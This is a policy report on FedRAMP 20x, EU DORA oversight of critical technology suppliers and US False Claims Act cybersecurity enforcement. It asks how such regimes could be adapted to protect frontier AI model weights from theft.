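Phase 1 tested the idea at the Low level and was open to any provider of cloud-native software. FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions between May 30 and August 18, 2025. GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP had authorized the first four services in July, within about two months of opening the pilot.

Published counts of Phase 1 authorizations vary between 12 and 13. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP 20x Pilot* counts 12. The 13 in FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* is the number of reviews FedRAMP completed during the phase, and these may not all have ended in authorization. The other 13 applicants had to wait, and a government shutdown from October 1 to November 13 lengthened the wait.

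FedRAMP still needed human reviewers despite automated evidence, and it was short of them. Pete Waterman, its director, said the program had 28 employees after losing more than 50 in fiscal 2025, and that its budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million. He also said at an industry event covered by MeriTalk that too many submissions "were not good enough".

Phase 2 tested the Moderate level from November 18, 2025 to the end of March 2026, and FedRAMP was much more selective about who could take part. FedRAMP's *The Work Continues* (2025) capped general participants at ten and required each to present a proposal before joining. Only three kinds of applicants were eligible: companies that had passed Phase 1, AI services with priority status, and makers of tools that help other companies with compliance.

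FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). The first three participants, Confluent, Meridian and Paramify, joined in early December 2025 and received their authorizations on March 6, 2026. Six more providers had theirs by April 27.

There is very little data on cost. Teuscher's submission took one or two full-time engineers, who used AI tools and built on the company's earlier audits. This is one participant's experience and excludes the assessor's fee. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed making providers report what they pay for assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Proposes Updates to Authorization Process* (2026). FedRAMP expected the old path to take a newcomer two or three years, and providers told GAO that it cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million. Comparing that timeline with the pilot dates makes 20x look somewhat faster than it is, because the pilot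 dates leave out the time companies spent preparing.

### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

FedRAMP ended 20x's pilot status in June 2026, when it released a single set of rules for both 20x and Rev5. The rules replace the term "FedRAMP authorization" with "certification". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that many people wrongly thought an authorization meant the whole government had accepted a service's risks. The rules also replace the old impact levels with four certification classes.

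| Class | Closest old equivalent | Opening date for 20x applications | 20x certifications in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a status for services preparing for authorization | August 3, 2026 | 7 |
| B | Low | August 31, 2026 | 12 from the pilots, none under the full rules |
| C | Moderate | August 31, 2026 | About 14 from the pilots, 1 under the full rules |
| D | High | Pilot planned for late 2026, full opening for early 2027 | None |

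The certification counts come from Will, who also reported that nearly 100 products had begun the process. The AI search company Perplexity, which was already certified at the Low level, earned the first full Class C certification in late October, about two months after applications opened.

Class A requires much less than the other classes. A provider can qualify with an existing SOC 2 Type II report, a private audit of how well a company's controls worked over a period, and only seven of the indicators apply. Once a federal customer is using the service, the provider has 12 months "to begin transition" to Class B or higher (FedRAMP, 2026). Because this deadline covers only the start of the transition, agencies could come to depend on a service before anyone has fully reviewed it, as they did with GCC High.

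Providers could start adopting the new rules on July 4, 2026, and the rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, with grace periods for some requirements. Providers can keep their Rev5 certifications for now, but they must replace Word and Excel templates with structured data files and look for all kinds of weaknesses instead of relying on monthly scans.

FedRAMP 20x will also replace Rev5's plans of action with lists of the weaknesses providers have accepted, because FedRAMP found that companies mostly used the plans to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. Listing accepted weaknesses is more candid, but agencies may lose promised repair dates that they could hold providers to.

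### The priority lane for AI

To join the priority lane that FedRAMP opened in August 2025, an AI chat service needs demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the council of agencies' chief information officers. It must also be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, and OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November.

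That date slipped, at least partly because the shutdown had stopped FedRAMP from meeting with providers. In December, FedRAMP (2025) said that three unnamed AI services had qualified for priority and would probably finish in January. Google's Gemini for Government received a Low certification on January 21, 2026, according to its FedRAMP marketplace entry, *Gemini for Government*. Perplexity followed on February 1, so Google's and Perplexity's services were probably the other two. OpenAI received its Moderate authorization in April.

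FedRAMP said it would assess the three services itself, which it had never done before. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own assessor, but it creates another. FedRAMP had told its board when it expected the authorizations, and it described its work as "legitimizing the use" of heavily discounted products. A reviewer who has announced a completion date has a reason to avoid finding serious problems. A regulator for AI developers that used its own inspectors would face similar pressure if the government were eager to use the developers' models.

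### Where the speed came from

Automation probably explains some of the speed. FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when submissions used a consistent data format, when providers clearly defined what counted as a failure, and when assessors had read the code behind the tests. This leaves reviewers much less to interpret than 800 pages of text would.

But FedRAMP changed several other things at the same time. Providers no longer had to find a sponsor, a change unrelated to automation. The scope also shrank, with 51 items to validate in the first pilot compared with 156 controls in Rev5's Low baseline. The rules in FedRAMP (2025) limited the pilot to services that ran on a cloud with an existing FedRAMP authorization and used only authorized third-party resources. Someone else had therefore already assessed the data centers and much of the underlying technology.

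The applicants were also easier to assess than average. Compliance software was the largest category in Phase 1, and companies that sell automated compliance evidence are unusually well prepared to produce it. All three companies in the first Phase 2 group had already passed Phase 1. FedRAMP described one of them, Meridian, as having a relatively simple product and infrastructure. Another, Paramify, sells a tool for meeting FedRAMP's requirements.

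Rev5 reviews also got much faster during the same period, although providers still submitted written plans. This suggests that better management and less exhaustive reviews can make the process much faster even without replacing those plans.

FedRAMP has not published data that would separate these causes. The pilots show that automated evidence is workable for small and fairly simple cloud services. The products now in the queue, including some from Anthropic and Cisco, will be a harder test, and so will Class D. It is too early to assume that a frontier developer's whole research environment could go through a similar process in three months.

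### What automated checks can miss

Automated checks are best at showing how systems are configured, such as which accounts can open a file, whether a disk is encrypted and which network connections a firewall allows. They can be repeated every day, which would suit AI developers because their systems change often. A 20x provider that makes a significant change notifies its customers and keeps reporting, without the complete new assessment that CMMC would require.

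A dishonest employee with legitimate access can pass all of these checks. A researcher who is authorized to read the weights, logs in with a hardware key and copies them to an approved server looks compliant at every step. Logs might reveal an unusual download, but only if someone has worked out what normal use looks like. The 2026 list includes staff screening only as a control related to its access indicators. A database record can show that a background check took place, but not whether the employee has since taken a bribe.

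The 46 indicators largely omit physical security, and none lists a related control from SP 800-53's families for physical protection, storage media or maintenance. This is reasonable for a software company that rents space in an authorized cloud, because the host's buildings have already been assessed. It would be a serious omission for an AI developer that trains models in its own data center, or in a newer cloud company's data center that has never been assessed under FedRAMP. Someone would still have to visit the site and check the locks, the cameras and the people who replace broken drives.

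A patient state attacker poses a different problem, because the evidence comes from the systems under attack. An intruder who controls the identity system might be able to falsify the list of accounts that the script collects. A more careful intruder could change no settings and use a stolen but valid login to take a little data each day, and the dashboard would show no failures. Penetration tests and active searches for intruders address this better than configuration checks, because they start from what an attacker might do.

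Providers can choose their own measurements, which adds to the difficulty. A company with 2,000 logins a day could report 99.9 percent compliance with its login policy even though two logins a day break it. An agency might reasonably accept that for an office tool, but if one of those logins belonged to an administrator of the servers that store model weights, it could be enough to let someone steal the weights.

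Assessors are meant to catch weak measurements, but in Phase 2 they were unsure how deeply or widely to test. Configuration data also doesn't show how a complex system fits together. Thousands of true-or-false results would not have given the reviewers of GCC High the encryption diagrams they wanted. FedRAMP says several Phase 2 participants supplied clear visual descriptions of their services without being told how to make them, so automated results and system descriptions can coexist, and a regulator should require both.

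### Indicators for systems that hold weights

About half of the indicators cover areas such as recovery, training and management, which affect theft of model weights only indirectly. The indicators on access, networks, inventories and logs are much more useful. To apply them to weights, a regulator would have to extend them beyond the systems that FedRAMP assesses and replace the measurements that providers choose with fixed ones. The table lists suggested tests for seven of these indicators.

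| Indicator | Possible test on systems that hold weights | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Generating inventories | Search storage every day for model files outside approved locations | Copies on devices that the search cannot reach |
| Restricting network traffic | Compare the data leaving these systems with a fixed limit | Theft on a physical drive |
| Ensuring least privilege | List every account that can read the weights and flag additions | Disloyalty among people who need access |
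| Authorizing just-in-time | Confirm that each grant of access has a stated reason and expires | Misuse during the approved period |
| Adopting passwordless methods | Flag any login without a passkey or hardware key | An intruder who takes over a session after login |
| Operating central, tamper-resistant logging | Confirm that records of access to weights reach a system that researchers cannot edit | Slow theft that resembles ordinary work |
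| Validating resource integrity | Compare the software on each server with a signed, approved version | Copying that changes nothing |

The network test would be the most valuable. In October 2026, FedRAMP linked its network indicator to the SP 800-53 control on preventing exfiltration, but the indicator still requires only a review of whether systems are "appropriately configured" to limit traffic. A regulator could add a numerical limit like the one RAND proposes and receive a daily reading. The reading would have to come from separate hardware on the outgoing connection, because an intruder could alter a figure reported by the servers.

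The indicators omit some important protections. None requires two people to approve copying the weights, and none covers the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. A regulator would have to take those requirements from RAND's benchmarks or the draft SL5 standard.

It would also have to restrict who sees the results. FedRAMP wants providers to share detailed evidence with every agency that might buy the service, because agencies need it to judge the risk. If a foreign intelligence service obtained an up-to-date list of failed checks for systems that hold weights, it would know where to attack. The developer could send the data to a small government team instead, through a channel at least as well protected as the weights.

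## How DORA supervises the suppliers that banks depend on

DORA lets EU supervisors examine a technology company because financial firms depend on it, even if it sells nothing to any government. Most suppliers are covered only through their contracts with those firms, but EU authorities also oversee 19 suppliers directly and can demand their documents and inspect their premises.

### The register and the contract

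Every financial firm must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services, according to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The register separates contracts that support critical or important functions from those that don't. Each year the firm tells its supervisor how many new contracts it has signed, with what kinds of suppliers and for what services. The supervisor can ask for the full register at any time.

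A bank that moves its payment system to a cloud company cannot easily tell how many competitors have done the same, but supervisors can find out by combining the registers.

DORA also prescribes what the contracts must contain. Every contract must name the countries where the supplier will process data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. It must also provide for the return of the bank's data if the supplier goes out of business. For critical functions, the bank needs much stronger terms:

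- precise performance targets;
- contingency plans that the supplier has tested;
- unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit for the bank and its supervisor;
- the supplier's cooperation in simulated attacks;
- a transition period long enough for the bank to move elsewhere.

Under DORA, a bank that screened payments with a language model would need the right to audit the model's supplier and a tested plan for replacing the model without disrupting payments.

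A bank's right to audit a supplier is useful only if the bank can exercise it. *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain* (Liber, 2026) notes that customers of cloud software often have limited visibility into their providers' security controls. A small bank may have neither the specialists to inspect a global cloud company nor the bargaining power to insist on changes, yet it remains fully responsible for complying with DORA. Direct oversight by an EU authority partly makes up for this weakness, because the authority is harder to put off than one customer among thousands.

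### How a supplier becomes critical

The three EU-level authorities are the European Banking Authority (EBA), EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). They decide together which suppliers are critical, using four criteria:

1. how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, given the number of its financial customers and their total assets;
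2. how important those customers are to the financial system;
3. how far they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, either directly or through a subcontractor;
4. how hard it would be to replace the supplier.

The third criterion matters for AI because banks often use a model through another company's cloud or software. A developer could therefore count as critical even if it has no contract with any bank.

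For the first list, the authorities began with data from the registers and then assessed suppliers together with national supervisors, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). (ICT is information and communications technology.) They planned to finish the assessments and notify suppliers by the end of July 2025, according to the law firm Katten's *ESAs publish guide on oversight of critical ICT third-party service providers*.

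A supplier then has six weeks to send a reasoned reply, and the authorities can ask it for more information. They published the list of designated suppliers on November 18, 2025, ten months after DORA began to apply. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, which fall roughly into five groups.

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
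| Data centers | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and business software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, SAP |

The authorities must update the list every year. A supplier not on the list can apply to join it, and the authorities have six months to decide. If a designated supplier is based outside the EU, financial firms may use it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated.

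### From examination to recommendation

The supplier's Lead Overseer is the one of the three authorities whose sector accounts for the most assets among the supplier's customers. If a cloud company served banks with €20 trillion in assets, insurers with €6 trillion and investment firms with €3 trillion, the EBA would be its Lead Overseer.

The Lead Overseer writes a yearly plan for each supplier, which has 15 days to comment on the draft. A joint examination team helps carry out the plan. Its members come from the EU authorities and the supervisors of the supplier's customers, so the team includes people who know how banks use the service. XBRL International's *ESAS unveil guide to DORA oversight for critical tech providers* (2025) describes a cycle of annual risk assessments, in-depth examinations, recommendations and follow-up.

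Examiners look at the service's security and availability, the physical security of data centers, incident handling, testing, and how easily customers can leave. They have three main ways to get evidence.

- **Requests for information.** The Lead Overseer can ask for contracts, policies, audit reports and incident reports. A simple request is voluntary, although the answer must not mislead. A formal decision makes the request compulsory.
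- **Investigations.** Examiners can go through records, take copies and summon the supplier's representatives to explain them.
- **Inspections.** Examiners can enter business premises and seal rooms or records. They normally give notice, but can arrive without it in an emergency or if a warning would defeat the purpose.

These powers would have helped FedRAMP's reviewers, who spent years asking Microsoft for encryption diagrams. A Lead Overseer could have required the diagrams by formal decision, set a deadline and imposed a daily penalty if Microsoft missed it.

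The Lead Overseer adopts recommendations within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection. It might recommend faster patching or stronger encryption, or object to contract terms that create a single point of failure. It can also advise a supplier against subcontracting critical work to a company outside the EU if the arrangement poses a clear and serious risk. Before the Lead Overseer issues a recommendation, the supplier has 30 days to explain how the change would affect customers outside finance.

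### What happens when a supplier refuses

The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. The consequences of a refusal depend on what the supplier refuses to do.

| What the supplier refuses | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Information required by formal decision | A daily penalty |
| An investigation, or an inspection in the EU | A daily penalty; for an inspection, supervisors may also make banks end their contracts |
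| A report on what it did about a recommendation | A daily penalty |
| The recommendation itself | Public naming if its explanation is inadequate; as a last resort, an order to banks to suspend or end their use of the service |
| An inspection outside the EU | No inspection; the overseer relies on the evidence it has |

The daily penalty can reach 1 percent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year. It stops when the supplier complies, or after six months at most. Before imposing it, the Lead Overseer must hear the supplier and give it at least 30 days to comply.

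For a supplier with a yearly turnover of €73 billion, the calculation is:

- €73 billion ÷ 365 = €200 million of turnover a day
- 1 percent of €200 million = €2 million a day
- €2 million × 182 days = €364 million

The maximum is therefore about 0.5 percent of annual turnover. That is a large penalty for withholding a document, but a company of that size could afford it if it had something serious to hide.

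The penalty also enforces cooperation rather than security. Suppose examiners find that too many of a cloud company's administrators can access customers' encryption keys, and the Lead Overseer recommends cutting the number. The company could reject the recommendation without risking a fine, even if its reasons were weak. It would risk a fine only if it also refused to report what it had done in response.

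The regulation bases the cap on the turnover of the "critical ICT third-party service provider" and does not specify whether a parent company's revenue counts. This could matter a great deal because the list names regional subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited.

Supervisors can put more pressure on a supplier through the banks that use it. They must tell banks about the risks behind a recommendation, and each bank has to take those risks into account. If a bank fails to do so, its supervisor can eventually order it to suspend its use of the service or end the contract. But the supplier is on the list partly because banks would struggle to replace it. Supervisors must weigh the disruption and give banks time to move, so a supplier may reasonably doubt that they would ever give such an order. FedRAMP had the same difficulty with GCC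 High once several agencies relied on it.

The regime is weaker still outside the EU, where an inspection needs the supplier's consent and the other country's authorities must not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. This is a large gap for overseeing an American AI developer, because EU examiners could demand its documents but could not enter a training site in Texas unless the company let them.

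### Threat-led penetration testing

Some financial firms must undergo simulated attacks called threat-led penetration tests. Supervisors choose the firms based on their importance to the financial sector, the danger their failure would pose to financial stability, and their technology risks. The smallest firms are exempt. Tests are usually three years apart, but a supervisor can shorten or lengthen that interval.

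A test runs roughly like this:

1. The firm decides which critical functions the test should cover, and its supervisor approves the scope.
2. Threat-intelligence specialists study who might attack the firm and how. If the firm uses its own staff as testers, the intelligence must still come from an outside company.
3. The testers turn that intelligence into a scenario. If a criminal group has been breaking into payment companies by phoning help desks and posing as employees, the testers might start with the same phone call.
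4. They attack the live systems that run the business, with safeguards to limit disruption.
5. The firm agrees a plan to fix what they found and sends its supervisor a summary. The supervisor then attests that the test met the requirements, which is a judgment on the test and not on the firm's security.

DORA's technical standards for these tests follow TIBER-EU, a framework that European central banks developed for simulated attacks on financial firms, based on threat intelligence. The largest banks must use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the supervisor approves, but must use external testers for every third test.

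Live testing shows how people and systems behave when they haven't been prepared for an assessor. It is also riskier, especially when suppliers are involved. A bank's critical function may run on a cloud shared with thousands of other customers, and a poorly run test could interrupt service for a hospital or an airline. DORA therefore allows a pooled test, in which the supplier hires an external tester, one bank directs the work, and the result counts for all participating banks. In an ordinary test, the bank has to secure the supplier's participation, so contracts for critical functions must require it.

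Threat-led testing would probably transfer to AI developers better than any other part of DORA. A test can show whether a skilled team can get a large file out even when a control list confirms that the developer limits outgoing data. The testers could try to steal a dummy file as big as the real weights and stored in the same way. Intelligence agencies could supply the scenario, since they know more than a private company about how foreign services recruit insiders or tamper with equipment.

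If the testers stole the dummy file, the developer would have clear proof of a serious weakness. A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence that the developer could withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state, which could spend years on the attack and bribe or threaten employees. Testing every three years would also be too infrequent for AI developers, because they rebuild their systems so often.

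Testers who attack systems that hold real model weights would themselves be a security risk. DORA requires testers to have a good reputation, to follow a recognized code or hold accreditation, and to carry insurance against misconduct. Insurance can compensate a bank for an outage, but it could not recover a copied model. These testers would need vetting as strict as the developer's most trusted staff receive, and the developer would have to guard their report just as closely.

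### The first year of direct oversight

Examinations had not yet begun when the authorities published the list in November 2025. In January 2026 they signed a cooperation agreement with the Bank of England and two other British regulators. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) says the authorities' first annual report attributed a third of technology failures to third parties. That supports the decision to supervise suppliers, though most failures had other causes.

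Britain began a similar regime in July, putting Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under financial oversight from July 13 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). All four are also on the EU list.

At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, EU officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to qualify for designation in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The authorities have not designated Anthropic or OpenAI and have set no timetable. A developer might welcome designation because it could reassure cautious banks.

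There is no public sign that a Lead Overseer has yet imposed a penalty. Business Quarter's account of the conference describes this power but mentions no case of its use. The Lead Overseer must publish every penalty unless publication would do serious harm, so a penalty against a company as prominent as Microsoft or Amazon would normally be hard to miss.

It is much harder to tell whether oversight has improved security. The Lead Overseer sends its recommendations to the supplier and to the banks' supervisors, but DORA does not require it to publish them. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell whether a supplier quietly fixed serious problems or the examiners found little.

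### Naming the firms that matter

With only 19 companies on the list, supervisors can examine each in some depth. A regulator could name the few frontier AI developers in the same way. DORA's procedure would work well for this because it uses published criteria, gives companies a chance to reply, and adds new companies through an annual review.

DORA's criteria for choosing which suppliers to supervise would not suit a regime for protecting model weights. They pick out suppliers whose failure would hurt their customers, but a developer can hold a dangerous model before it has any customers. Under the fourth criterion, a supplier also matters less if its customers can easily switch to a competitor, yet having close competitors does not reduce the harm from stolen weights. A regime for weights would have to select developers by what their models can do, or are likely to be able to do once training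 ends.

It would also have to move faster. The first designations took ten months, and they relied on a record of contracts that already existed. An AI developer could train and release several models in that time. A regulator could avoid this delay by applying basic duties as soon as it notifies a developer, and letting the developer argue its case while those duties are in force.

### Supervising the companies that host weights

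DORA offers a way to deal with copies of its models that an AI developer keeps on another company's machines. Many AI developers, like banks, run their most important systems on a few cloud providers. The provider's staff control the building and the hardware, and may control much of the software. Under DORA, the bank stays responsible for its own systems, but EU examiners can also examine the cloud provider directly. The list of suppliers under this oversight includes Equinix and InterXion, which run data centers that other companies use to provide their services.

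An AI regulator could divide responsibility in the same way. The developer would be responsible for its weights wherever they were, and the regulator would examine the companies that host them. One examination of a large cloud company could cover its handling of several developers' weights. It could also cover the company's administrators, whom a developer has little power to vet.

The regulator would need something like DORA's register to know which hosts to examine, with each developer listing every company and site that held its weights, including subcontractors. DORA's rule requiring advance notice of a change of location would be even more useful here than in banking, because the regulator could check a new data center before the weights arrived. The register would be valuable to a spy, so very few people should have access to it.

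DORA inspections cover only the systems that a supplier uses to serve financial firms or that contribute to those services. A cluster that a cloud company has set aside for training an AI model would normally fall outside them, even if it stood next to the servers that run a bank's payments. The inspections would cover shared parts, such as the login system for administrators or the guards at the gate, and these might improve as a result.

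The final sanction would also work poorly. A bank can move its data from an insecure cloud provider to another provider, but few hosts have enough advanced chips to train a frontier model. A developer ordered to leave its host might have nowhere to go, and if it found a new host, it would have to move the weights there. A regulator would do better if it could, unlike the Lead Overseer, order the host to fix the weakness and fine it if it didn't.

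## The enforcement record against suppliers

DORA lets EU supervisors fine a supplier for withholding information, but not for poor security. American law has a similar limit. When a supplier breaks a security promise, the US government relies mostly on the False Claims Act, which applies only if the supplier knowingly made a false claim for payment.

### How a broken promise becomes a false claim

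Suppose a machine shop signs a defense contract that requires all 110 measures in SP 800-171, skips half of them and sends DoD an invoice every month. Even if the parts are good and the prices are correct, an invoice can be false if the shop asks for money while hiding that it has broken an important condition of the contract. A false security score that helped the shop win the contract can also make its later invoices false.

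To be liable, the shop must have acted knowingly. *31 USC 3729* (2012) defines this as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth, or reckless disregard for it. A chief executive who refuses to open a consultant's report is therefore at risk, but an honest mistake is not enough for liability.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court made this harder to prove in 2016, when it held that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing about a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation is not material. A contractor that honestly reports a very low score and gets paid anyway therefore has a good defense.

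A supplier that loses in court owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. The penalty ranges from $14,308 to $28,619, according to Phillips & Cohen's *False Claims Act Penalties Annual Increase for Inflation*, and OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* left it unchanged this year. If the machine shop sent 24 invoices and its missing security cost the government $1 million, it would owe $3 million in damages and between $343,392 and $686,856 in penalties. The $1 million is the hardest figure to establish, because DoD received usable parts and there is no easy way to put a price on the missing protection, or on what a foreign government gained if it copied the drawings.

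Private citizens can file these suits on the government's behalf. The court keeps the complaint secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the suit succeeds, the whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 percent of the recovery, according to the department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

### A small but growing part of fraud enforcement

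In October 2021, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco launched the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to use the False Claims Act against contractors and grant recipients that misrepresent their security. JD Supra's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* counts at least fifteen settlements since then. The Justice Department has dropped the initiative's name but still brings the cases, according to *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown.

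The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments* fact sheet reports that the department recovered over $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025, and that such settlements more than tripled in each of the past two years. If the tripling refers to money recovered, the total for fiscal 2023 was below about $6 million.

Cybersecurity cases still account for less than 1 percent of recoveries under the False Claims Act. Total recoveries exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, including more than $5.7 billion from health care. Raytheon paid $428 million that year to settle claims that it had overcharged the military, about 50 times what it and another company paid over claims of weak security.

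### The main cases

The table lists nine settlements from 2022 to 2026. In most of them, the supplier did not admit the allegations.

| Supplier and year | Sum | Conduct | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security requirements in federal contracts | Its former senior director of cybersecurity |
| Penn State, 2024 | $1.25 million | Lacked required controls and did not adequately plan to fix the gaps | The former chief information officer of its research laboratory |
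| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | Reported a false score and lacked many controls | Its head of security |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | $8.4 million | Did not meet security requirements in defense contracts and subcontracts | Raytheon's former director of engineering |
| Illumina, 2025 | $9.8 million | Sold agencies gene-sequencing systems with software vulnerabilities | A former director at the company |
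| Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital, 2025 | $1.75 million | Did not meet security requirements in an Air Force contract | The companies themselves |
| Georgia Tech, 2025 | $875,000 | Ran a cyber-defense laboratory without antivirus software | Members of its cybersecurity team |
| LOGZONE, 2026 | $507,144 | Lacked important controls while working on two Navy contracts | Government assessors |
| Honeywell Aerospace, 2026 | $2.04 million | Ran two internal networks that fell short of SP 800-171 | A current or former employee |

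Some of these settlements included companies other than the one with weak security. Nightwing had bought a business from Raytheon's parent company in March 2024, and Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025) shows that the allegations concerned Raytheon and a former subsidiary. Gallant Capital, a private equity firm, settled alongside Aero Turbine, and both received credit for cooperating, according to the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. Investors therefore have a reason to check a developer's or contractor's security claims before buying the company.

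In another case in the fact sheet, Health Net Federal Services, which administered health benefits for military families, and its parent company paid $11.2 million. The government alleged that Health Net did not scan for known vulnerabilities on time and ignored reports from outside security auditors and its own audit department. Nobody made the company fix the problems the auditors had found.

Small manufacturers have also settled. Swiss Automation, a precision machining firm accused of failing to protect technical drawings, settled for about $420,000 in December 2025, according to Lollar's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again*.

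### MORSECORP's score of 104

MORSECORP did work for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021, it told DoD that it had scored 104 out of 110 on SP 800-171, which would have meant only a few gaps. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142.

A score of minus 142 means the company had lost 252 of a possible 313 points. Even if it had failed every five-point requirement, it must have left at least 56 requirements unmet to lose that many points. More than half the list was therefore missing or incomplete, including measures against serious attacks on the network.

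MORSECORP left the old score in DoD's system for almost a year. Its head of security filed a whistleblower suit in January 2023, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, and the government served a subpoena that March. The company corrected the score in June.

Unusually, MORSECORP admitted these facts when it settled. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company also admitted that it had used an outside email host for more than four years without making sure the host met requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. The whistleblower received $851,000, or 18.5 percent of the settlement.

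LOGZONE's scores were even further apart. The company had given itself a perfect 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026), but DoD's assessment center scored it at minus 170 in 2024. A government inspection found the gap and led to the referral to the Justice Department. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* points out that the case did not involve an insider.

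Two firms are too few to show how common such scores are, and both came to the department's attention because something was wrong. But their cases add to the 2019 audit's evidence against self-assessment.

### What Honeywell paid

The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Honeywell Aerospace contains enough detail to infer how the parties arrived at the sum, which few settlements do. Honeywell agreed to pay $2,042,518.80, of which $972,628 was restitution, so the total was exactly 2.1 times the restitution. If the restitution represents the government's loss, as it normally does, Honeywell paid well under the triple damages it might have faced at trial.

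The whistleblower received 18.4 percent, or about $376,000, and Honeywell agreed to pay another $350,000 toward legal costs. The company cannot charge the settlement or its own legal expenses to government contracts. The agreement also ended the whistleblower's workplace retaliation claims, so the reward may have had to compensate for a damaged career.

The whistleblower sued in March 2022, and the government alleged that the networks remained noncompliant until the end of 2023. *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gap* (Wulf, Belk and Tarosky, 2026) dates the settlement announcement to September 1, 2026, more than four years after the suit was filed. A suit that slow can recover money, but it is a poor way to get a dangerous weakness fixed.

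### Criminal charges

The False Claims Act is a civil law, but prosecutors can also bring criminal charges for fraud. In December 2025, a grand jury indicted a former senior manager of a cloud contractor for allegedly deceiving the government about the contractor's FedRAMP controls. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identified the contractor as Accenture Federal Services. The charges are two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit.

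The Army used the platform for payroll, pensions and benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the indictment alleges that the manager made false statements from March 2020 to November 2021 to obtain and keep a FedRAMP High authorization. Security plans allegedly described multifactor authentication, continuous monitoring and other protections as "fully implemented" when they were not. Presentations to assessors and Army officials allegedly used old diagrams of the platform.

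Prosecutors say a colleague repeatedly warned the manager. Kratos, which also assessed Microsoft's GCC High, allegedly reported that the contractor had not properly implemented more than 100 controls and other requirements. If the allegations are true, an outside firm found the problems and someone inside the company hid them from the people deciding on authorization.

The manager asked the court to make prosecutors list every allegedly false statement. Judge Loren AliKhan refused on June 17, 2026, finding that the indictment and other disclosures gave enough detail to prepare a defense. At that point, the case was awaiting trial and prosecutors had handed over more than 17 million pages of evidence.

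Whatever the verdict, the case matters for deterrence because the defendant is an individual. A company can treat a settlement as a business cost, but an executive who signs a false security plan risks prison. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the executive knew, and in a large company the person who signs the plan may be several steps removed from the engineers who know it is wrong.

### Losing the government's business

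An agency can stop buying from a supplier without proving fraud, by refusing to award a contract, ending an existing one or debarring the company. Debarment excludes a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. A contractor without the CMMC status that a contract requires is ineligible for that contract. These lost awards leave little public record, because a firm that knows it cannot qualify may never bid.

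The Treasury canceled all 31 of its contracts with the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton in January 2026, after an employee of the firm had stolen and leaked confidential tax returns between 2018 and 2020. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton* blamed the firm for failing to protect taxpayers' data. The contracts were worth only $4.8 million a year, but Axios' *Treasury cancels Booz Allen Hamilton contracts, sending stock plunging* (2026) reported that the company's shares plunged. Booz Allen earns nearly all its revenue from the federal government, so investors had reason to worry about its other contracts.

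In October 2026, the FBI took the narrower step of removing an Accenture contractor after an intrusion that may have exposed sensitive information about FBI employees, according to *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The FBI's cyber chief blamed a contractor's failure to install an available fix. The agency responded to the security failure itself and did not have to show that anyone had lied.

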